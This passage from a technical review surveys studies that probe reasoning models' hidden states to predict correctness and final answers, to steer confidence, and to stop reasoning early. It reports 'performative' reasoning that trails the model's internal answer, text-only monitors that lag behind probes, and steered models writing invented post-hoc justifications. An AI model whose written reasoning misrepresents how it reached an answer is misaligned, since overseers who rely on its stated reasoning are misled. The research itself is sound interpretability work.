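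*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop in four other models, again to near chance. They sampled 32 traces per question from Qwen3-4B, Gemma3-4B, the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used hidden states from about 15% of the way through each trace. Averaged over the models, ROC-AUC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within a question on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles.

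Both results concern early positions, whereas Zhang and colleagues used hidden states at points where the model had just written an answer. Bulut predicts that Zhang and colleagues' scores would also shrink substantially in a within-problem test, but did not run one. Their exit test doesn't show whether the prediction is right, because a probe that only recognised easy questions could stop early on those, let the hard ones run, and so beat a rule that stops every trace after the same number of answers.

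Later in a trace, there is good evidence that hidden states carry information about correctness beyond the question's difficulty. He and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from the last phase of reasoning, using pairs of right and wrong traces for the same question. For the Llama distillation, the probes' within-question scores were 0.75 on GSM8K, 0.87 on MATH-500 and 0.94 on the logic puzzles. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models that run on local devices, compared the hidden state before the model answered with the one after. On medical exam questions, ROC-AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.83. The first figure can only reflect the question, so the increase must come from the answer.

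The evidence for a signal before any answer appears is weaker. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model that passes text through the same layers several times. On traces that had not stated an answer in the first 48 tokens, a probe predicted eventual correctness with a ROC-AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier that used the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the estimates are imprecise. The probe did not beat every classifier based on visible text across questions, but some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

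Tests on larger models have not resolved the issue. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the trace in nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probe for the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.977 in cross-validation on 100 problems, but that model is not a reasoning model. The only reasoning model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, whose probe scored 0.852 on separate test problems. For several of the non-reasoning models, the probe rated wrong traces worse than right traces for the same problem. For the reasoning model, the difference was in the opposite direction and not significant, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces.

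The most damaging errors for an exit rule are wrong answers that the model itself accepts as right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes on Qwen models to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. The probes were accurate on ordinary cases but performed at or below chance on cases the model had misjudged. Such a probe may be measuring how readily the model accepts the reasoning, which usually matches whether the reasoning is valid.

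### Predicting the final answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied the second target in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that mostly test recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. All have four options, so a probe can output a probability for each letter. The label was the letter the model eventually chose, whether right or wrong.

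For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best probe on a single token's hidden state predicted the final answer only 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace, when guessing would give about 25%. Zhang and colleagues had succeeded with equally simple probes, but they always used the token at which an intermediate answer ended. At an arbitrary token, the hidden state may encode a detail of the current sentence rather than the final answer.

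Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes. An attention probe classifies a weighted average of the hidden states of all the tokens so far, at one layer. It learns how much weight to give each token, so a few informative tokens can dominate even if they are far back in the trace. The researchers trained the probes on traces cut at random points so that they would work at any length. The best probe reached 87.98%.

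An attention probe sees the whole question, so it might learn to work out answers instead of reading them from the model. As a check, the researchers trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is a weak control, because no probe could learn to predict random labels for new questions. Better evidence comes from provisional answers, which Boppana and colleagues call forced answers and obtained by comparing the model's probabilities for the four letters. On MMLU-Redux, forced answers also matched the final answer far more often than chance from the beginning of the trace, so the model itself could already produce the answer.

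### When the text lags behind the hidden states

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe and forced answers with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text written so far and had to name the answer the model was heading for or reply "N/A". On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answers were accurate early, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together.

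To summarise this, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose in each successive 5% of the trace and averaged the difference from the monitor's. A value near zero means that the answer became readable in the text at about the same rate as inside the model.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
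| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to define the term "New World Order" by choosing from four options. A probe on its hidden states gave one option a probability above 90% before the first reasoning step. The model then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

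The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but only partial for gpt-oss-120b. Some of the gap also comes from the monitor's instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A monitor that required less evidence would have named answers sooner. An option could also have a high probability early in the trace without the model having settled on it, for instance because the text is about to mention it.

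Probes can also read the answer earlier in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, the best probes averaged 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. Larger models can recall more of these answers without reasoning, so the answer is available for more of the trace. For the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

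In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar lag in nine models, including Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 27B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. For their main measurement, they applied the model's own output layer to hidden states from earlier layers (the logit lens), which required no trained probe. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3. On average, whether the model was committed matched whether the text had already stated the answer on 61.9% of steps.

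In 58% of the mismatches Li and colleagues recorded, the probability of the correct answer hardly changed while the text continued. To test whether such text mattered, they replaced it with other material, and accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Because their measure tracks the correct answer, it provides little information about traces in which a model settles on a wrong one.

### Reconsiderations in confident traces

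If much of the text is performative, phrases such as "let me reconsider" might be too. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step at which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations made up 1.5% of steps in these confident traces and 3.3% in the others. All three kinds of event together made up 2.0% and 4.5%, respectively. In gpt-oss-120b, reconsiderations made up 4.3% of steps in confident traces and 6.8% in the others, a smaller relative difference than in DeepSeek-R1. The paper's abstract describes such events as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The rates don't support this, since DeepSeek-R1's confident traces still contained nearly half as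 many events per step as its other traces.

Sometimes the probe's prediction does change when the model reconsiders its answer in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe gave that answer a probability of about 90%. At step 38 the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

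But the timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's confidence is too inconsistent for an exit rule to rely on. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond this pattern disappeared, and for gpt-oss-120b the reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window and the threshold for a large shift.

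### Stopping when the final answer is predictable

Boppana and colleagues also used their probe to stop reasoning early. They ended DeepSeek-R1's trace once the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, and took that option as the answer.

| Questions | Threshold | Full-reasoning accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 95% | 97% | 68% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 97% | 50% |

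A model that answers 90% of questions correctly would drop to about 87% if it kept 97% of its accuracy. The abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't state the thresholds. Savings and accuracy both depend on the threshold, so a saving means little without the accuracy at the same threshold.

The probe was trained only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, it remained well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1 but was overconfident for gpt-oss-120b. The transfer for DeepSeek-R1 was better than Zhang and colleagues had found between mathematics and logic, though MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond have the same four-option format.

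The accuracy in this test is that of the letter the probe chose, since the model never had to answer. Using the probe's choice avoids generating a provisional answer, but it works only when the possible answers are known in advance. For an open-ended question, a system would have to end the reasoning trace early and let the model write its answer, and Boppana and colleagues did not measure how accurate those answers would be.

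### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Researchers test whether a model uses the information about correctness in its hidden states by steering, which means adding a vector to those states while the model runs. If the model relies on the direction that a probe associates with right answers, adding a vector in that direction should change its reasoning.

*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) ran the most controlled test, training a tiny model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target number and write "BACK" whenever it gave up on an approach. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. By the end of a trace, probes predicted success with a ROC-AUC of about 0.94. The researchers also tried intervening on the model's hidden states along directions built in three ways, at many places in the model,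 but none consistently improved its reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues had little more success steering two ordinary Qwen models, raising accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and lowering it by 6 in one setting. Replacing hidden states with ones from correct traces sometimes reduced accuracy to zero. They describe the signal as "diagnostic, not causal", but a replacement that makes the model incoherent is weak evidence about what the original hidden states were doing.

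Steering worked better for He and colleagues, who learned a separate direction for each phase of the reasoning by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%, correcting 38.7% of the wrong answers and making 3.3% of the right ones wrong. Steering had the most effect in early phases, although probes separated right from wrong traces best in late ones.

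These experiments aimed to improve answers, not to stop reasoning earlier. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) is more relevant to when a model stops. It identified a direction in a Qwen model's hidden states that tracks problem difficulty, and shifted the hidden states along it before reasoning began. This changed the probe's estimate of difficulty in later layers, but the model reasoned for just as long.

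## Whether a readable answer is a settled decision

When a probe can predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the first reasoning step, it is tempting to conclude that the model has already decided. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. The probe predicts the model's final answer on questions it was not trained on.
2. It does so using information in the hidden states, not patterns it has memorised or an incidental clue such as the position in the trace.
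3. The information concerns the final answer, not something that often coincides with it.
4. The information influences which answer the model eventually gives.
5. Further reasoning would not change that answer.

Boppana and colleagues' accuracy figures support the first claim, but the others need separate tests. To claim that the model also stops thinking because it has decided, researchers would have to show that the same information affects when it stops.

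### Present, extractable and used

A hidden state can contain information that a particular probe fails to extract. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes did little better than guessing, while their attention probes succeeded on the same model. A powerful probe can also be accurate because it has learned much of the task itself, instead of extracting the answer from the hidden state.

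Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same design on arbitrary labels. The difference between the two is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its probes with two controls. The first gives all hidden states at the same position in the chain the same random label, which a probe can predict on new examples only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, with a ROC-AUC higher by more than 0.26 on average in each of the two models tested, so they were using more than position.

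Neither control shows that the model uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hidden state can predict a behaviour because something earlier in the model affects both. To rule this out, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, they learn only what that change does under the conditions they tested.

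### The next mention or the final answer

A model that compares several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe might therefore seem to detect the model's decision when it is only detecting the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities with DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles in which no surface feature identifies the correct candidate. With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-4B wrote its reasoning as ordinary text and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. From correct responses that named a wrong candidate before the right one, the researchers took the hidden state at the token before the first wrong mention. They trained one probe on these states to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict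 the final answer.

Both probes score each candidate k as follows:

sₖ = (Ux)ᵀ(Vaₖ)

Here x is the hidden state, and aₖ is the model's representation of candidate k. The learned matrices U and V reduce each of these to four numbers, and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Chance accuracy is higher for the next mention because that candidate is always wrong, so a probe could improve its accuracy just by excluding the right one.

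| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

A probe could read Qwen3.5-4B's final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, the probe's accuracy was 18.2%, about chance. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a lasting decision, its accuracy should not have fallen so soon after the model wrote the answer.

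The low accuracy for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding the correct candidate's representation to each of Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states, then retrained the probe. It scored 97.5% with the signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth. All three are above the 22.1% it scored on the unaltered states, so the probe could detect even a weak signal of this kind. But the model may represent its eventual answer in another form, which this test would miss.

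A larger probe, with 6.3 million parameters, did no better in a separate test on hidden states from before the reasoning began. It memorised its training examples, reaching 95.9% on them, but no probe in that test exceeded 19.3% on new ones.

### The opposite result in thinking mode

Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking switched on. They used attention probes like those of Boppana and colleagues to predict either the model's final answer or the next option letter it mentioned, and compared the two at every position where these letters differed. At one of the two layers tested, the final-answer probe was 62.8 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, while the next-mention probe was only 23.0 points more accurate. The final-answer probe also had the larger advantage at the other layer.

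The probe tracked the model's answer rather than the correct one. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. It already beat the baseline by 40.2 points at positions before any option letter had appeared, so it was not copying a letter from the text.

The two advantages are not directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention keeps changing. Always predicting the best single letter for each question, chosen with hindsight, would score 100% on the final answer but only 57.7% on the next mention.

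Several conditions differed between the two experiments:

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Thinking mode | off | on |
| Positions | just before a wrong candidate's first mention | wherever another option comes up within 64 tokens |
| Input to the probe | one hidden state | nearly all hidden states so far |
| Responses | correct only | correct and wrong |

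Han and colleagues tried to run both tasks under the MMLU conditions to find out which difference mattered. The next-mention probes did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so the comparison has no result for that task. In an exploratory run, Qwen3.5-4B gave the same order on MMLU as Qwen3-8B, though it had given the opposite order on DecisionDepth. A change of model is therefore probably not needed to explain the reversal.

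### How far ahead the answer is readable

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the task matters. It uses the same kind of probe on 12 tasks but does not test for the next mention. The probe, called Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a small trained adapter and then the model's own output layer to predict the final answer.

In the Parity task, the model must determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe on Qwen3-32B gave the final answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.94 after the last. On multiple-choice questions about common sense and general knowledge, the answer was partly readable from the start of the trace. Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic horizon", by which they mean that hidden states mainly support the next few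 steps instead of encoding a plan for the whole trace.

Sound step-by-step counting should also produce the late jump on Parity, because each new occurrence of the digit flips the answer between even and odd, and a running count doesn't give the answer until it is complete. The difference between Han and colleagues' two results may have the same cause, since DecisionDepth also requires several steps, whereas many MMLU questions depend on recall.

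Even when a probe can read the answer early, the signal can be weak. On almost all tasks, the early probe predictions were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers with thinking switched off. The first hidden states also predicted trace length poorly, except on tasks where it could be inferred from the length of the input. These results give little evidence that the model plans its stopping point at the start.

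### Changing the readable answer

Han and colleagues tried two interventions to test whether the readable candidate affects the final answer. In the first, they steered hidden states towards a different candidate. They checked the method by applying it when Qwen3.5-4B was about to state its final answer, where an effect was most likely, and it changed none of 400 answers. Its failure elsewhere is therefore not evidence about what the model uses.

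Just before the model named a candidate, they then replaced the whole hidden state at one layer with the state from just before it named a different one. The next mention switched to the new candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

The switch to the other name at the next mention was nearly inevitable, because the replacement state contained what the model needed to write it. The stability of the final answer is more interesting but inconclusive, because the swap left the earlier reasoning intact and the model could have worked out its answer from that. The researchers also treated this experiment as exploratory and had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

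Better causal evidence comes from tasks where the answer is readable before the reasoning starts. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered models towards the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. When the steering worked, the written reasoning sometimes contained invented justifications or did not support its conclusion. An early internal state can therefore influence the final answer, although strong steering also damaged the reasoning more generally.

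These results do not show that the answer could no longer change. In corruption tests, Scalena and colleagues found that altering numbers in the later reasoning could still change an answer that had apparently settled.

### Changing the model's confidence

Other experiments have tested whether a model's confidence affects when it stops. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and the 32B Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but usually repeated it several times.

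After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings to get a confidence direction. Adding this direction at the last token of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be one like "wait" or "but" by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

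The vector also changed the length of the trace. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding it from a mid-trace proposal onwards, the rest of the response was 1,323 tokens shorter on average, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting the vector made the response 2,511 tokens longer.

To check whether the confidence vector simply made the model stop, the researchers built a second vector from the difference between each trace's last proposal and its earlier ones. The second vector changed backtracking about as much as the confidence vector did but had far less effect on the model's stated confidence. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions.

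Raising confidence from the start of the trace shortened responses by 8.4–20.0%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of that loss but roughly halved the average reduction in Olmo's response length.

These experiments show that increasing a model's confidence can make it stop sooner, but they don't show that differences in confidence normally determine when it stops. In unsteered traces from Qwen3 and Olmo, hidden states further along the confidence direction were more likely to belong to the final proposal, but this was not true for the distilled model. In some traces, the model also wrote about how long it had spent, then gave up and settled for an answer.

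Steering along a confidence direction may not affect how long a model reasons, even when the direction can be read from its hidden states. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) derived a confidence direction for Qwen3-8B from a guessing game, and steering along it reduced backtracking on AIME problems. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) rebuilt the direction for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. There it distinguished hidden states before a successful guess from those after it with a ROC-AUC of 0.78, but steering along it had no clear effect on how long the model reasoned about mathematics.

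The evidence on correctness directions is even weaker. Nwadike and colleagues changed the length of traces by steering their tiny model, but in one test even a vector they had optimised for correctness fixed only 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clearer effect in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, whose error rate on factual questions ranged from 61% to 52% depending on the direction of steering, while steering in random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. That experiment did not measure thinking length.

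A model can also use confidence for one decision and not for another. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that Gemma 3 27B was less likely to decline a question when they raised its confidence and more likely to when they lowered it. But they built the vector they used to change its confidence partly from the model's preference for answering over declining, and the model answered without a reasoning trace.

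### What an exit rule needs

An exit rule can work without this causal evidence, as long as its early answers to new questions are about as accurate as those from full reasoning. It does not matter whether the probe has detected a decision, an easy question or the next word. But the probe must be reliable at the positions where the rule uses it. If it detects the option the model will mention next rather than its final answer, the rule could stop the model just as it is about to consider and reject a wrong option.

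Xu and colleagues built a rule of this kind from an early signal that they do not regard as a plan. If a probe is confident enough about the answer after the first five tokens of the trace, the rule skips the rest and Qwen3-32B answers with thinking switched off. With the stricter of two thresholds, the rule skipped thinking on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Across all 12 tasks, it skipped thinking on only 2.8% of questions, and average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

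## The stopping token: when it becomes likely and what it does when inserted

An exit rule could stop the model's reasoning when the probability of the end-of-thinking token rises, without needing a probe or a provisional answer. This would save tokens only if the probability rises after further reasoning has stopped being useful and well before the model ends the trace by itself.

### The token's rank through a trace

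Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, tracked the end-of-thinking token in three distillations of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded its rank, which is its place when all the tokens in the vocabulary are sorted by probability, and describe four phases:

1. While the model restates the problem, the token falls below 10,000th place.
2. As the model finds an approach, the token climbs back to about 1,000th.
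3. During the main reasoning, with its checks and changes of direction, the token moves between about 100th and 1,000th.
4. Once the model has reached its conclusion, the token rises steadily to first place.

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, which ends a trace only when the stopping token is the most likely next token. Every completed trace must therefore end with that token rising to the top rank, but the steadiness and late timing of the rise are informative.

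Li and colleagues cut reasoning traces at different percentages of their length on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracy of the resulting answers levelled off after about 60% of the trace, when the stopping token's median rank was still near 1,000th. They call this gap between accuracy levelling off and the stopping token becoming likely "cognitive lag". It may be partly because DeepSeek-R1's training never rewarded shorter traces.

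Reasoning added little on this benchmark, so the levelling off is less dramatic than it sounds. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% with no reasoning, 59.4% after a quarter of the trace, 63.6% after half, 65.7% after three-quarters and 65.9% after all of it. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 77.4% with no reasoning to 82.4% after half the trace and 85.3% after all of it.

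The median rank is also a poor guide to how ready the model is to stop. Most positions fall in the middle of a sentence or calculation, where a closing tag would be out of place even if the answer had long been settled. Rank doesn't show probability either, since a second-ranked token may have a 45% or a 0.1% chance of coming next. Measuring the closing tag only at the ends of sentences, and comparing its probability with that of the most likely alternative, avoids both problems.

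### Competition from "wait"

The end-of-thinking token often competes with "wait". The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if "wait" has a probability of 0.88, the end-of-thinking token can have at most 0.12.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. The responses contained an average of 106 "thinking tokens", which are words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however". In the 100 responses that used "wait" most, the word appeared 492 times, and the model had given it an average probability of 0.88 in those places. They conclude that the model is systematically overconfident in the word.

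The average of 0.88 is high partly because it covers only places where the model wrote "wait", in responses full of the word. Suppose "wait" has a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at nine others. Its average probability is 0.18. But the model will write it, on average, 0.9 times at the first position and 0.9 times in total at the other nine, so the average probability at the places where it appears is 0.5. The 0.88 figure does show that some uses of "wait" are close to automatic, but not how often the model reaches a position where "wait" is that likely.

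Ding and colleagues also tested whether one "wait" makes another more likely. They inserted the word into 100 responses that had none, and its probability over the next 20 positions rose about 100-fold. The word may still have been unlikely at most of those positions, since an increase from 0.001% to 0.1% would also be 100-fold. But 96% of the original responses contained "wait" more than once, which is consistent with one "wait" making another more likely.

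A model is in a "thinking trap" when it keeps checking an answer it already has until it runs out of tokens. Wrong responses contained twice as many thinking tokens as right ones, but hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so this comparison can't show that thinking tokens do harm. Penalising eight of these words during generation was a better test. On MATH-500, it shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens each, and accuracy stayed about the same at every level of difficulty.

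That result does not carry over to harder problems and stronger models. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models with a similar method, NoWait, which suppresses words like "wait" and "hmm". On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons, by about nine percentage points on average. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all twelve. Blocking such words everywhere evidently prevents some useful checks along with the unnecessary ones.

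### Searching for traces that end sooner

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that the model can recognise the right moment to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability because it considers only one next token at a time.

They start from the ratio of the first correct step, a measure much like Chen and colleagues' efficiency score. It is the number of the step where the correct answer first appears, divided by the total number of steps, counting each line as a step. If the answer first appears in line 12 of 20, the ratio is 0.6. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distillation reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses from each of three models had a ratio below 1, and Qwen3-8B did little better than the much smaller distillation.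 But one extra line brings the ratio below 1, so this count includes responses that merely restated the answer before stopping.

Huang and colleagues then searched for shorter traces. Instead of writing one trace, their procedure keeps m unfinished traces, called branches, and works as follows:

1. Take the 2m most probable next tokens for each branch, which gives 2m² possible continuations.
2. Score each continuation by the average log-probability of all its tokens so far, and keep the best m.
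3. If the end-of-thinking token is among the 2m candidates for any branch, accept that branch as a finished trace.
4. Let the model write its answer from the finished trace by greedy decoding.

The score in step 2 for a trace of k tokens is

Φ = (1/k) Σ log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. As a comparison, they also ran a version that looks only at the newest token. Take one branch whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and another with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.95. The comparison version prefers the second branch because 0.95 is higher than 0.5. The average log-probability is −0.34 for the first and −0.55 for the second, so the main version prefers the first, which has been likely throughout.

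They tested both versions on 100 MATH-500 problems with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation. They used four branches, which gave eight candidate tokens per branch, and varied how high the end-of-thinking token had to rank among the eight.

| Method | End-of-thinking token accepted in | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | – | 0.84 | 3,126 |
| Search by newest token | top 8 | 0.79 | 1,712 |
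| Search by newest token | top 4 | 0.89 | 2,176 |
| Search by average log-probability | top 8 | 0.92 | 2,213 |
| Search by average log-probability | top 4 | 0.91 | 2,212 |

The search by average log-probability solved eight more problems than random sampling and used 29% fewer thinking tokens. Changing how high the end-of-thinking token had to rank hardly mattered, because on branches with a high average log-probability the token was usually at or near the top as soon as it appeared. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model ends a good line of reasoning with confidence.

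### Does the model know, or does the search select?

A simpler explanation is that the search tries many continuations and stops at the first one that ends, which would shorten traces even if the model ended them at random. Suppose each continuation has a 5% chance of ending the trace at each step, regardless of progress toward an answer. A single trace would run for 20 steps on average. With eight continuations at each step, the chance of at least one ending is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so the search would end after about three steps on average.

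One of Huang and colleagues' controls supports this reading. Ordinary beam search also keeps the branches with the highest scores, but unlike their search, it doesn't accept a branch as soon as the end-of-thinking token appears. For Qwen3-8B, on 100 MATH-500 problems, responses averaged 4,526 tokens with random sampling, 4,655 with beam search and 2,946 with their search. Beam search should also have found short traces if confident reasoning were naturally short, so the rule for accepting a finished branch accounts for the shortening.

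Huang and colleagues explain that beam search often drops the branch that ends, because a branch that continues scores higher. This fits poorly with their claim, because if the average log-probability measures the model's confidence, the model was more confident in continuing than in stopping in these cases.

Early acceptance can't be the full explanation, since it should lower accuracy, as it did in the search by newest token (0.79). Scoring the whole branch more than recovered the lost accuracy. Most likely, the acceptance rule makes traces short and the score steers the search towards sound reasoning.

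The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. This test limited responses to 10,000 tokens, so a long trace could be cut off before reaching an answer, and random sampling drew from the entire vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens. With a limit of 32,768 tokens and the least likely tokens excluded, the same model scored 91.6% on all 500 problems, about the same as the search scored on its 100.

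None of the controls sampled several complete traces and kept the first to finish, which would have shown how much of the benefit comes from selection alone. An earlier result cited by Huang and colleagues suggests this method would do fairly well. On competition problems, the shortest of several responses from QwQ-32B was right two percentage points more often than a randomly chosen one and used 31% fewer tokens.

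The experiments show that these models can produce shorter correct traces than they usually do, and that the probability of a whole trace helps to find them. They don't show whether a model can detect, partway through an ordinary trace, that it is time to stop, because the search can switch to another trace that happens to end.

### From search to training

Searching token by token takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues built a version that needs less, called SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), which extends each branch by a whole reasoning step at a time. For each of the m branches, the model samples 2m next steps, and SAGE keeps the m branches with the highest average log-probability. It accepts the first branch whose newest step ends with the end-of-thinking token. With four branches, SAGE matched the token-level search on the same 100 problems, with an accuracy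 of 0.92 and 2,234 thinking tokens.

SAGE still has to generate several continuations for every one it keeps. To get shorter traces without this extra generation, Huang and colleagues used SAGE in training. In their method, SAGE-RL, the model makes eight attempts at each question, two with SAGE and six with ordinary sampling. As in ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The SAGE attempts are more often right, so training makes similar text more likely. The training formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so tokens in short correct attempts are reinforced more strongly than tokens in long ones.

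The table compares the original models with versions trained in the ordinary way and with SAGE-RL, using the same algorithm, GRPO, in both cases.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distillation, 7B | none | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| | ordinary | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| | SAGE-RL | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |
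| Qwen3-8B | none | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| | ordinary | 93.6% | 4,470 | 66.6% | 13,981 |
| | SAGE-RL | 95.0% | 3,015 | 66.6% | 10,052 |

Huang and colleagues cut response length roughly in half with almost no loss of accuracy. The trained models need no search when they run, and they stopped sooner after first writing the correct answer. Ordinary training also shortened responses, so SAGE accounts for only part of the reduction. Training limited each attempt to about 8,000 tokens, less than half of what Qwen3-8B normally writes on an AIME 2025 problem, so an attempt of the usual length would often have earned no reward.

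These results show that SAGE-RL is a useful training method whichever explanation of the search is right. A model can learn to imitate short, correct traces whether or not it already had an internal signal for when to stop.

### Stopping when the token is nearly the favourite

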